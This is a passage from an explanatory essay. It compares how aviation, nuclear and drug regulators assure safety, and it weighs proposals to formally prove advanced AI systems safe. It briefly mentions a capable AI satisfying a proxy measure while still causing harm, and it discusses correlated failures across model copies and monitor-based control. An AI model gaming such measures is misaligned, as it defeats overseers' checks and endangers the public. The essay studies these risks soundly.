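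| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Networks that no longer learn, up to level C |

The draft standard is the most explicit about criticality. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by committee members to an FAA meeting, states that developers may not use the draft standard for functions above level C. The standard covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example. The committee received about 1,800 comments on an early ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

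Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will similarly reject, at least initially, applications that use machine learning in level A or B components. EASA also sorts AI by the role of the people who use it, from assistance (Level 1) through cooperation under human oversight (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3). These levels are separate from the letters in DO-178C, so an AI system that only advises a pilot is at Level 1 even though bad advice could have serious effects.

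The 2025 proposal is EASA's response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the 2025 document as a proposal.

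In an early project, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. A bad recommendation would have only minor effects, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The conventional algorithm presumably gave Collins a good source of correct answers, which developers of a network that detects runways in fog do not have.

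None of these early approvals would let a system keep learning in service. The FAA calls a network that no longer changes "learned AI" and one that adapts during operation "learning AI". It accepts that a manufacturer may collect flight data and train an improved version on the ground, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no fixed version to approve. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and expected learning systems to stay at the research stage for more than three years.

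The restriction to level C also limits neural networks to uses where testing can feasibly show that failures are rare enough. The guideline for a major failure condition is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, which by the rule of three takes 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred simulators could run that many in about four months. They would need more than 30 years for a hazardous condition and more than 3,000 for a catastrophic one. Regulators have not given this as their reason for the limit. Simulator hours are also good evidence only if they resemble real flights.

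The draft standard leaves out information security, which the committee plans to cover in a separate report. A manufacturer could therefore follow it without showing that its network resists deliberate attacks. The FAA roadmap discusses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly as tools for engineers who develop and review aircraft systems.

### Limiting a learned component with a monitor

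Engineers may be able to use a neural network in a more critical function if conventional software limits what the network can do. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a simple monitor watches the aircraft or the network's outputs and hands control to a backup system if it detects a violation of a safety limit.

For example, a network might steer an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera, while a monitor uses satellite navigation to measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline and applies the brakes if it strays more than two metres. Engineers can develop the monitor and the brake control under DO-178C without understanding the network's weights.

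The FAA lists several questions a manufacturer would have to answer about such a design. One is why the aircraft should not always use the backup if the backup is safe. This is easy to answer on the taxiway, because an aircraft with its brakes on cannot reach the runway. The FAA also asks how anyone knows the monitor is correct and how confident they can be in the backup.

It would be a mistake to multiply the failure rates of the network and the monitor, since both may fail in the same difficult conditions. Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a safer calculation in 2012. They multiply the network's failure rate by the probability that the monitor contains any relevant fault. If the network strays once in 1,000 hours and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is fault-free, the combined risk is at most

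1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour.

The calculation does not require the network and the monitor to fail independently, because a fault-free monitor catches every violation, however difficult the conditions, and a faulty one is assumed to catch none. The result meets the guideline for a major failure condition. To reach one in a billion with the same network, engineers would have to be 99.9999% sure that the monitor is fault-free, which would be very hard to justify.

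The backup also has to be safe at the moment it takes over. Braking unnecessarily on a taxiway causes a short delay, but a false alarm just before touchdown could cause an accident. The monitor also needs to recognise danger without relying on the network. It can easily check speed, height or distance from a line. But if the network's job is to spot other aircraft in camera images, the monitor can only catch a missed aircraft if it has another source of information, such as radar or a transponder signal. Birds and some small aircraft carry no transponder, and these are among the objects a camera would be most useful for detecting.

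## What does drug approval establish about harm?

FDA approval means the agency has judged that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label describes. Companies report how often side effects occurred in their trials, but the law sets no maximum rate. The Future of Life Institute is therefore wrong to treat drug approval as a numerical limit on harm. Still, drug trials provide more direct evidence than reactor or aircraft risk assessments, because they count what happens to patients and compare them with similar people who did not take the drug.

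### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died. The company had not tested the syrup for safety, and no law required it to. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA raised no objection within a set time, the company could sell the drug.

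The next major reform followed the thalidomide disaster, in which more than 10,000 babies worldwide had severe birth defects after their mothers took the drug. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug. The 1938 law had worked, but alarm over the disaster helped Congress pass a stricter one. Since 1962 the FDA has had to refuse any new drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, according to a Supreme Court decision published by FindLaw. Companies also have to wait for the agency to approve a new drug before they can sell it.

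The current text of govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the company's tests show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company. The tests must show that the drug is safe for the use on the proposed label. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the FDA has not judged whether it is safe for those.

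Evidence of effectiveness must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug works. The law sets no failure rate for safety and no minimum benefit.

### The trial phases

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials, which may start 30 days later unless the agency objects.

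| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | Learn how the body handles the drug and what doses people tolerate |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit, choose a dose and find common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Confirm the benefit and collect more evidence on safety |
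| 4 | Varies; takes place after approval | Study long-term effects, rare harms or new groups of patients |

A company relies mainly on pivotal trials, usually part of phase 3, to show that its drug works. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers quoted by The Hospitalist.

### What randomisation and the 5% threshold show

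Suppose 2,000 people with high blood pressure join a trial. A computer randomly assigns half to a new drug and half to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. The groups may differ in age, diet or genes, but only by chance. If fewer people in the drug group have strokes, either the drug helped or the difference arose by chance.

Statisticians use a significance threshold to limit how often they mistake luck for a real effect. At the usual threshold of 5%, a drug that does nothing will still produce a "significant" difference in 5% of trials. It will look harmful in half of those trials and helpful in the other half, so it has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work.

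FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that the chance of a false conclusion depends partly on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. So a drug with a positive trial doesn't necessarily have a 97.5% chance of working. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that doesn't. The trials will pick out 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the positive results will be wrong. If 500 of the drugs work, under 3% of the positive results will be wrong.

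Randomisation makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not necessarily with the people who will take the drug later. If the trial excludes patients with kidney disease, it provides little evidence about them.

The 5% threshold is also a poor test for side effects. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 5 to 10 in 1,000. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss this, because a difference of five heart attacks could easily be luck. The company could then accurately report "no significant increase in heart attacks".

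### One pivotal trial or two?

For decades the FDA interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two positive trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as results for a closely related disease. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had relied on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 had most often been supported by one study.

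In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made one pivotal trial the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they accepted that a second trial cuts the chance of a useless drug succeeding from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000 (2.5% × 2.5%). But they argued that the second trial, which may cost $30 million to $150 million, is less necessary now that researchers often understand how a drug works and can measure its effects in the body.

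Prasad and Makary's case depends on how many of the drugs that companies choose to test actually work. If only 100 of the 1,000 drugs in the example work, a second trial reduces the share of approvals that are wrong from 20% to less than 1%. If most of them work, a second trial makes much less difference. Prasad and Makary are also right that a second trial doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first, such as an outdated treatment in the control group. They get their figure of 6 in 10,000 by assuming that luck is the only source of error, just as an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of two generators assumes that they don't share a fuel tank.

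Both men had left their posts by June, when the FDA issued its draft guidance. It allows a single trial to suffice if there is strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or if the trial itself is highly persuasive. The FDA may ask for a stricter threshold when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and may accept a looser one for a rare or deadly disease. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), points out that the agency might now have to justify asking for a second trial. The draft is not binding, and the FDA took comments on it until 22 September.

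Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the change and expected it to affect mainly drugs for common diseases. Millions of people may take these drugs, so a rare side effect can harm many of them. A company that runs one trial instead of two will often have safety data on fewer patients. The draft guidance says that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small or too short to assess safety, in which case the company may need a bigger, longer or additional trial.

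### Is there an acceptable level of side effects?

The FDA considers a drug safe if its expected benefits outweigh its risks. All medicines can have side effects, as an agency official explains in FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, so the agency couldn't approve any drug if it required drugs to be harmless. Reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit is, and whether doctors can manage the risks. They record their reasoning in a structured framework that sets no numerical limit on harm.

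Drug regulators tolerate much more harm from some drugs than from others. Docetaxel is a chemotherapy drug for breast cancer and several other cancers. According to its label, 19 of 965 patients with advanced breast cancer and normal liver function, or 2%, died of causes possibly or probably related to the treatment. The FDA approved it because the cancer was likely to kill these patients and the drug could slow it down.

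RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the US in 1998. It caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants, most of whom survived, and the manufacturer withdrew it within about a year. The risk was about 200 times lower than docetaxel's, and the harm was usually less severe, but doctors were giving the vaccine to healthy babies, and the virus killed only a few dozen American children a year. The virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, and some doctors thought the vaccine would still have saved many more lives there than it took.

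Thalidomide is now sold in the US. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer. Because it can cause severe birth defects, the FDA requires pregnancy tests and contraception for patients who could become pregnant. A fixed limit on the severity or frequency of side effects would probably have kept the drug from cancer patients too.

The FDA sometimes sets a numerical limit on the risk of a particular harm. In 2008, after concerns about the diabetes drug Avandia, it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show with 95% confidence that their product did not raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events by more than 80%. If the data could not rule out an increase of more than 30%, they usually had to run a further trial after approval. The FDA replaced this guidance with a more flexible draft in 2020. The 2008 limits came closest to what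 the institute describes, but they covered only one kind of harm in one class of drugs, and they limited the increase in risk over a comparison group.

The institute's claim is true if an "acceptable level" means whatever level the FDA accepts for each drug, but that reading does not support the fixed risk limits that the institute wants for AI. Tegmark's earlier claim, that drug companies need some quantitative bound on side effects, is closer to what trials provide.

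### How rare a harm can trials exclude?

FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) sets out how many people should take a drug before approval if patients will use it long-term for a condition that is not life-threatening. The guideline, known as ICH E1A, came from a joint project of regulators and companies in Europe, Japan and the US. It expects:

- about 1,500 people to take the drug in total, including short-term use;
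- 300 to 600 to take it for six months;
- at least 100 to take it for a year.

By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 people suffers a certain harm, its true rate is probably no higher than

3/1,500 = 1 in 500.

The limit is weaker for harms that appear only during longer use. The guideline puts it at 3 in 100, based on the 100 people who take the drug for a year. It also states that trials are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

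If 10 million people later take the drug, a harm at the 1-in-500 limit would affect 20,000 of them. A harm that occurs in one user in 10,000 would affect 1,000 of them, but there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 people in the trials would have it.

The guideline recommends testing more patients in some cases, such as when animal studies suggest a delayed harm, when similar drugs have a known rare side effect, or when the benefit is small. After RotaShield, two companies each tested a new rotavirus vaccine in a trial of more than 60,000 infants because they had to look for one specific, uncommon harm. Researchers can't choose a sample size this way for a harm they haven't thought of.

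The figure of 1 in 500 is also optimistic for many harms. It applies to events that would almost never happen without the drug, so a single case would stand out. Heart attacks are common among older people even without the drug, so a drug can cause many extra ones without anyone noticing.

### The Vioxx case

The FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs, in May 1999. More than 5,000 people had taken part in Merck's main arthritis trials, well above the number in the guideline, and the agency saw no clear sign of heart problems in the results.

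The first strong warning came the next year from the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx, 20 had heart attacks, compared with 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients, while Vioxx was harmless to the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, so Merck's argument was a weak basis for reassurance. The FDA did not add the results to the label until April 2002.

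A later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. There were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx, and 0.78 on placebo. That is about one extra event a year for every 140 people taking the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after roughly 20 million Americans had used it.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. They applied the increase in risk found in studies to the number of prescriptions, so the estimate could be well off. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be 8,800 cases.

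The extra risk in APPROVe was much higher than 1 in 500 a year, so rarity alone does not explain why the harm went undetected earlier. Merck's earlier trials were mostly short and did not focus on the heart, and many of their patients would have been at risk of heart attacks anyway. A large, long trial with a placebo group could have revealed the danger before approval.

### Surveillance after approval

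The FDA continues to monitor a drug's safety after it goes on sale. Companies must pass on reports of serious side effects, and doctors and patients can send in their own. These reports help the FDA spot unusual harms, but it cannot calculate from them how often those harms occur, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. The FDA therefore also searches insurance claims and medical records covering millions of patients.

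If a new risk emerges, the FDA can require a warning on the label, order further studies or restrict who may receive the drug. Congress strengthened these powers in 2007, partly in response to Vioxx. The agency can also withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately, but cannot delegate that power to the FDA.

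Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, examined all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted three kinds of event after approval: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and public safety announcements. As Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported, 32% of the drugs had at least one such event over a median of 11.7 years. There were 123 events in all:

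- 61 boxed warnings;
- 59 safety announcements;
- 3 withdrawals.

This does not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of the drugs. Only about 1% left the market for safety reasons, and the others remained available with better information about their risks. Downing saw the results partly as a sign that the agency takes its job seriously. But he told Pharmacy Times that the risks emerged on average four years after approval, when many patients had already taken the drugs.

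Safety events were more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and two left the market for safety reasons. This figure is not directly comparable with Downing's 32% because the study also counted less serious label warnings. Earlier approval means patients take a drug while doctors know less about it, which many people with advanced cancer would accept.

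### Harms that strike everyone at once

Drug trials produce useful rates of harm because the product and the patients are well defined. Everyone in the treatment group takes a known dose of the same substance for the same condition, and the control group shows what would have happened without it. The patients' outcomes are also largely independent. One person's bad reaction to a pill does not damage anyone else's liver, so 1,500 patients provide close to 1,500 separate observations.

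Independence can fail even for medicines. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold batches of polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive. About 200 people were left with some paralysis and ten died, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children. A field trial the year before had safely vaccinated more than 400,000 children, but its doses came from other manufacturers, so adding more patients would not have exposed a mistake at Cutter's factory. To catch such mistakes, regulators inspect factories and test batches, and US law lets the FDA refuse to approve a drug if the manufacturing controls are inadequate.

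Now imagine a hazard that harms every user on the same day, on average once in ten years. If 1,500 people use the product for six months and nothing happens, they have accumulated 750 person-years. The rule of three seems to show that each user's risk is at most 3/750, or 1 in 250 a year. But all of them lived through the same six months, so the trial observed only half a year in which the hazard could occur. The real upper limit is

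3/0.5 = 6 events a year,

which excludes almost nothing. Adding a million more users would not change it. An AI model can create this kind of hazard if attackers discover a weakness in every copy at once, or if many copies respond to the same event in the same harmful way.

Surveillance after release also works less well when the first failure harms everyone, because the regulator has no early cases to learn from. With Vioxx, the heart attacks happened one at a time over several years, so the FDA could add warnings to the label and Merck could withdraw the drug.

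## Where is mathematical proof used, and what could it cover for AI?

Aviation and nuclear engineers use formal proof to show that some of their software meets a written requirement or cannot make certain kinds of error. Nobody proves that an aircraft won't crash or that a reactor won't melt down, and drug approval doesn't involve formal proof. Some AI researchers want to go much further and prove that a powerful AI system cannot cause serious harm.

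### Flight software

DO-333, a supplement to aviation's software standard DO-178C, sets out how developers may, but need not, use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, explains that some testing is always necessary and that a formal model must represent the real thing conservatively. For example, a model of an altimeter might let it show any height within 100 feet of the true one. If the software is proved safe for all those readings, it is also safe with a real altimeter that is never more than 50 feet out, but the proof does not cover an altimeter that can be 300 feet out.

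Airbus began using formal tools in 2001, ten years before the supplement. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, describe several of them:

| Tool | What it helps prove | What the proof relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Each function in the code meets its detailed requirements | The written requirements and a simplified stand-in for any other function it calls | Whether the requirements are right and the functions work together |
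| Astrée | The program cannot make run-time errors, such as dividing by zero | A cautious approximation of how the program behaves | Whether the program does the right thing |
| aiT | No task takes longer than a calculated time | A model of the processor and its memory controller | Whether the results are correct |

*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that Airbus used the proof tool Caveat in place of unit tests, which check one function at a time, for a critical application on the A380. If a function must limit a rudder command to 30 degrees either way, a tester might try 29, 30 and 31 degrees. A proof can cover every number the computer can represent, but it can't show that 30 degrees is the right limit. Similarly, a proof would not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because the A320's spoiler software did what its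 requirements specified.

Checking functions separately also overlooks mismatches between them. If one function supplies a height in feet and another treats it as metres, both may still meet their own requirements. Airbus was developing proofs for groups of functions to catch such mistakes.

A proof about the code that programmers write may also not hold for the machine code that the aircraft runs, because the compiler that translates one into the other could introduce errors. Airbus therefore needs tests on the real hardware or a separate proof that the translation is correct.

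### Sizewell B's protection software

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in eastern England that started up in 1995, has a computer system that shuts down the reactor if measurements such as pressure go out of range. Westinghouse supplied the software, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. According to a minister's 1991 answer in the UK Parliament, *Sizewell B*, nuclear inspectors would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case.

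To support that case, analysts examined the code mathematically after Westinghouse wrote it, as Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. They used MALPAS, a set of tools that trace how a program's outputs depend on its inputs and help prove that the code meets its specification. Engineers also used MALPAS to check that the compiler had translated the code correctly, according to the Wikipedia article *MALPAS Software Static Analysis Toolset*.

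The analysis covered the software, but not the sensors, the wiring or the choice of accidents in the specification. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and a proof about the code could not show whether the system met it. The plant also has a secondary protection system that does not use computers.

Britain has continued this practice at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in southwest England. The operator must have the protection software independently checked before loading fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020). Atkins, the engineering firm hired to check the software, expected the work to be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS.

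The energy company EDF must use static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software in its highest safety class. EDF also proves that this code has no run-time errors, according to *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, a page by MathWorks, which sells Polyspace. British nuclear practice therefore comes closer than American aviation to requiring proof, but only for software.

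### Why nobody proves a drug safe

A formal proof that a drug is safe would need an accurate mathematical model of the human body, and no such model exists. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates how far away one is. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and some side effects take years to appear.

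Drug trials avoid this problem, because researchers can count heart attacks without understanding every step between swallowing a pill and having one.

### The proposals to prove AI safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AGI, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Their plan has three main steps:

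1. Neural networks learn how to perform a task.
2. AI tools turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification people have approved.
3. Computer chips check the proof and refuse to run any code that lacks one.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark said that a proof checker needs only about 350 lines of code. People could therefore use a proof from an AI system they do not trust, as long as they trust the checker and the specification.

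Tegmark's example was a small neural network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automatic tool turned the network's method into a short program, and the researchers proved that this program adds all numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. This worked because addition has an exact definition, which good medical advice lacks.

Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with easier ones. They think it would be quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This would be very useful but would not stop a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password.

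They also compare their plan with drug approval, in which a company must "prove" to FDA experts that its product meets safety standards. The company does this by persuading the experts with trial data, but Tegmark explicitly wants something stronger than persuasion for AI.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a broader version of the idea. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell. Their approach combines:

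- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows how reliably the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a delivery robot, the world model might describe the robot's brakes and how pedestrians move, and the specification might forbid collisions with people. If the model assumes that nobody runs, the guarantee does not cover a child chasing a ball. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of human behaviour and requiring the robot to be safe for all of it. However, a robot that allows for everything people might do might hardly move.

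Dalrymple and colleagues do not insist on a proof that harm is impossible. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and accept the top three levels, which include a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. They also give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. Suppose that a robot provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The chance that the robot meets the specification in the real world is then at least

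(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the robot takes 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. To be 99.9% sure, the developer would need a model that is wrong no more than about once in a million steps. By the rule of three, the developer would need three million independent steps without a model error to support that figure with 95% confidence. Even with the proof, somebody still has to gather statistical evidence of how accurate the model is.

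Dalrymple and colleagues describe other industries more carefully than the Future of Life Institute does. They correctly write that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices face exceptionally rigorous certification, and they argue that AI systems with similar potential for harm should meet standards at least as strict. They do not claim that those industries prove their products safe. However, they write that developers in other industries use probabilistic assessments to show that they meet "required societal risk thresholds". This describes the Dutch limits on nuclear accidents reasonably well, but US regulators set no such threshold as a condition for licensing a reactor.

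### The collision-avoidance networks

One of the best-known proofs about neural networks in a safety role concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

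Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. It then scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means the drone can stay on course. Each network has 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, and each neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. Checking every combination of these neuron states separately would mean examining 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

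Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program that avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that breaks a stated rule and often shows that many of the combinations cannot matter. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input it covers. Katz and colleagues checked ten rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good enough score if the other aircraft is far away and much slower | Proved for 41 networks; the program ran out of time on 4 |
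| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft straight ahead (two rules) | Each proved for 42 networks |
| The network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network checked |
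| The network never advises a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | The program ran out of time on the one network checked |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |
| Three other rules about consistent advice | Each proved for the one network checked |

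The program found that two rules were false, but people had to decide whether each failure mattered. One rule failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable, which means the rule had been too strict. The other failure was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, so they planned to retrain the network.

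Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the measurements could alter the advice. For three of the five inputs they chose, they proved that no change up to the largest size they tried would do so. For the other two, they found changes that did.

None of these results proves that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision, a question Katz and colleagues left for future work. The proofs do not cover whether the sensors are accurate, how quickly the drone turns or what the other aircraft does next. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so a supposed proof had a small chance of being wrong.

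Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 13 million times as many. Later tools can handle networks with millions of weights, mostly for narrow questions such as whether a small change to an image alters the label the network gives it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Katz and colleagues' method to a type of network common in image recognition, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the technique could work on real networks.

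Size is one obstacle, and defining what to prove is another. Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but they have no similar way to specify which of the messages a chatbot might receive would help somebody build a weapon.

### Can anyone prove the specification?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal errors, but the check did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If both figures are right, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

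A rule such as "the AI system causes no catastrophe" is much harder to check than a rule about landing software. Somebody would have to define "catastrophe" and predict the consequences of everything the system might say or do. A proof can show that one formal statement follows from another, but not that a definition captures what people mean by "catastrophe".

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They note that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that "harm" itself is vague. If developers used something easier to measure instead, a capable AI system might satisfy the measure while still causing harm. They also accept that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that depends on facts about human cells.

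Another problem is knowing whether a proof applies to a particular product. Dickson asks how someone using a chatbot over the internet could tell that the proof describes the system they are using. Inspectors could check, but they would need continuing access to the company's hardware and code.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems a much smaller problem than the others, including the missing facts about people, because current theories are extremely accurate for ordinary machines.

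Defenders of the approach reply that Dickson attacks an extreme version of it. Martinez Suñé points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. This answers the charge that advocates demand perfection. But a probability calculated from a world model is an estimate, like a reactor's core-damage frequency, and can be wrong for the same reasons.

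### Narrower properties and machine-written proofs

A stronger reply is that developers could prove useful things without defining catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers might prove that such a machine compares every order with a list of dangerous sequences and rejects any match. Biologists would have to write the list, and the machine might accept a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include. But it would reliably block the listed ones, provided nobody tampered with the hardware.

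Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants researchers to try several approaches, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

The labor required has been a major barrier to proving even narrow properties. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about 11 person-years on a proof covering roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI tools are now reducing that labor. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications, for which language models had to write code and prove it correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. The programs were mostly small, and the models did not have to write the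 specifications themselves.

In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reported that an AI system had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The system had also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later tested the new version and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a fault in a part of the library that the proof did not cover. He found no such memory error in the verified code itself, but users could still have had a security problem because of the errors outside it.

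At least for writing code and proofs, results like these weaken Dickson's argument that AI will not help much until it is superintelligent. He had already accepted that AI was likely to help with proofs, and expected writing specifications and modelling the world to be harder. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, thinks much of the plan would come too late to be useful, but that AI could still help make ordinary software more secure.

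### Does the institute's top tier go beyond the precedents?

The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 would allow an AGI only with a formal proof that it meets its specifications, which is a stricter requirement than regulators set for reactors, aircraft or drugs. The FAA lets manufacturers use proofs for software but does not require them. British nuclear operators have to analyse their most critical software but don't have to prove that the reactor is safe.

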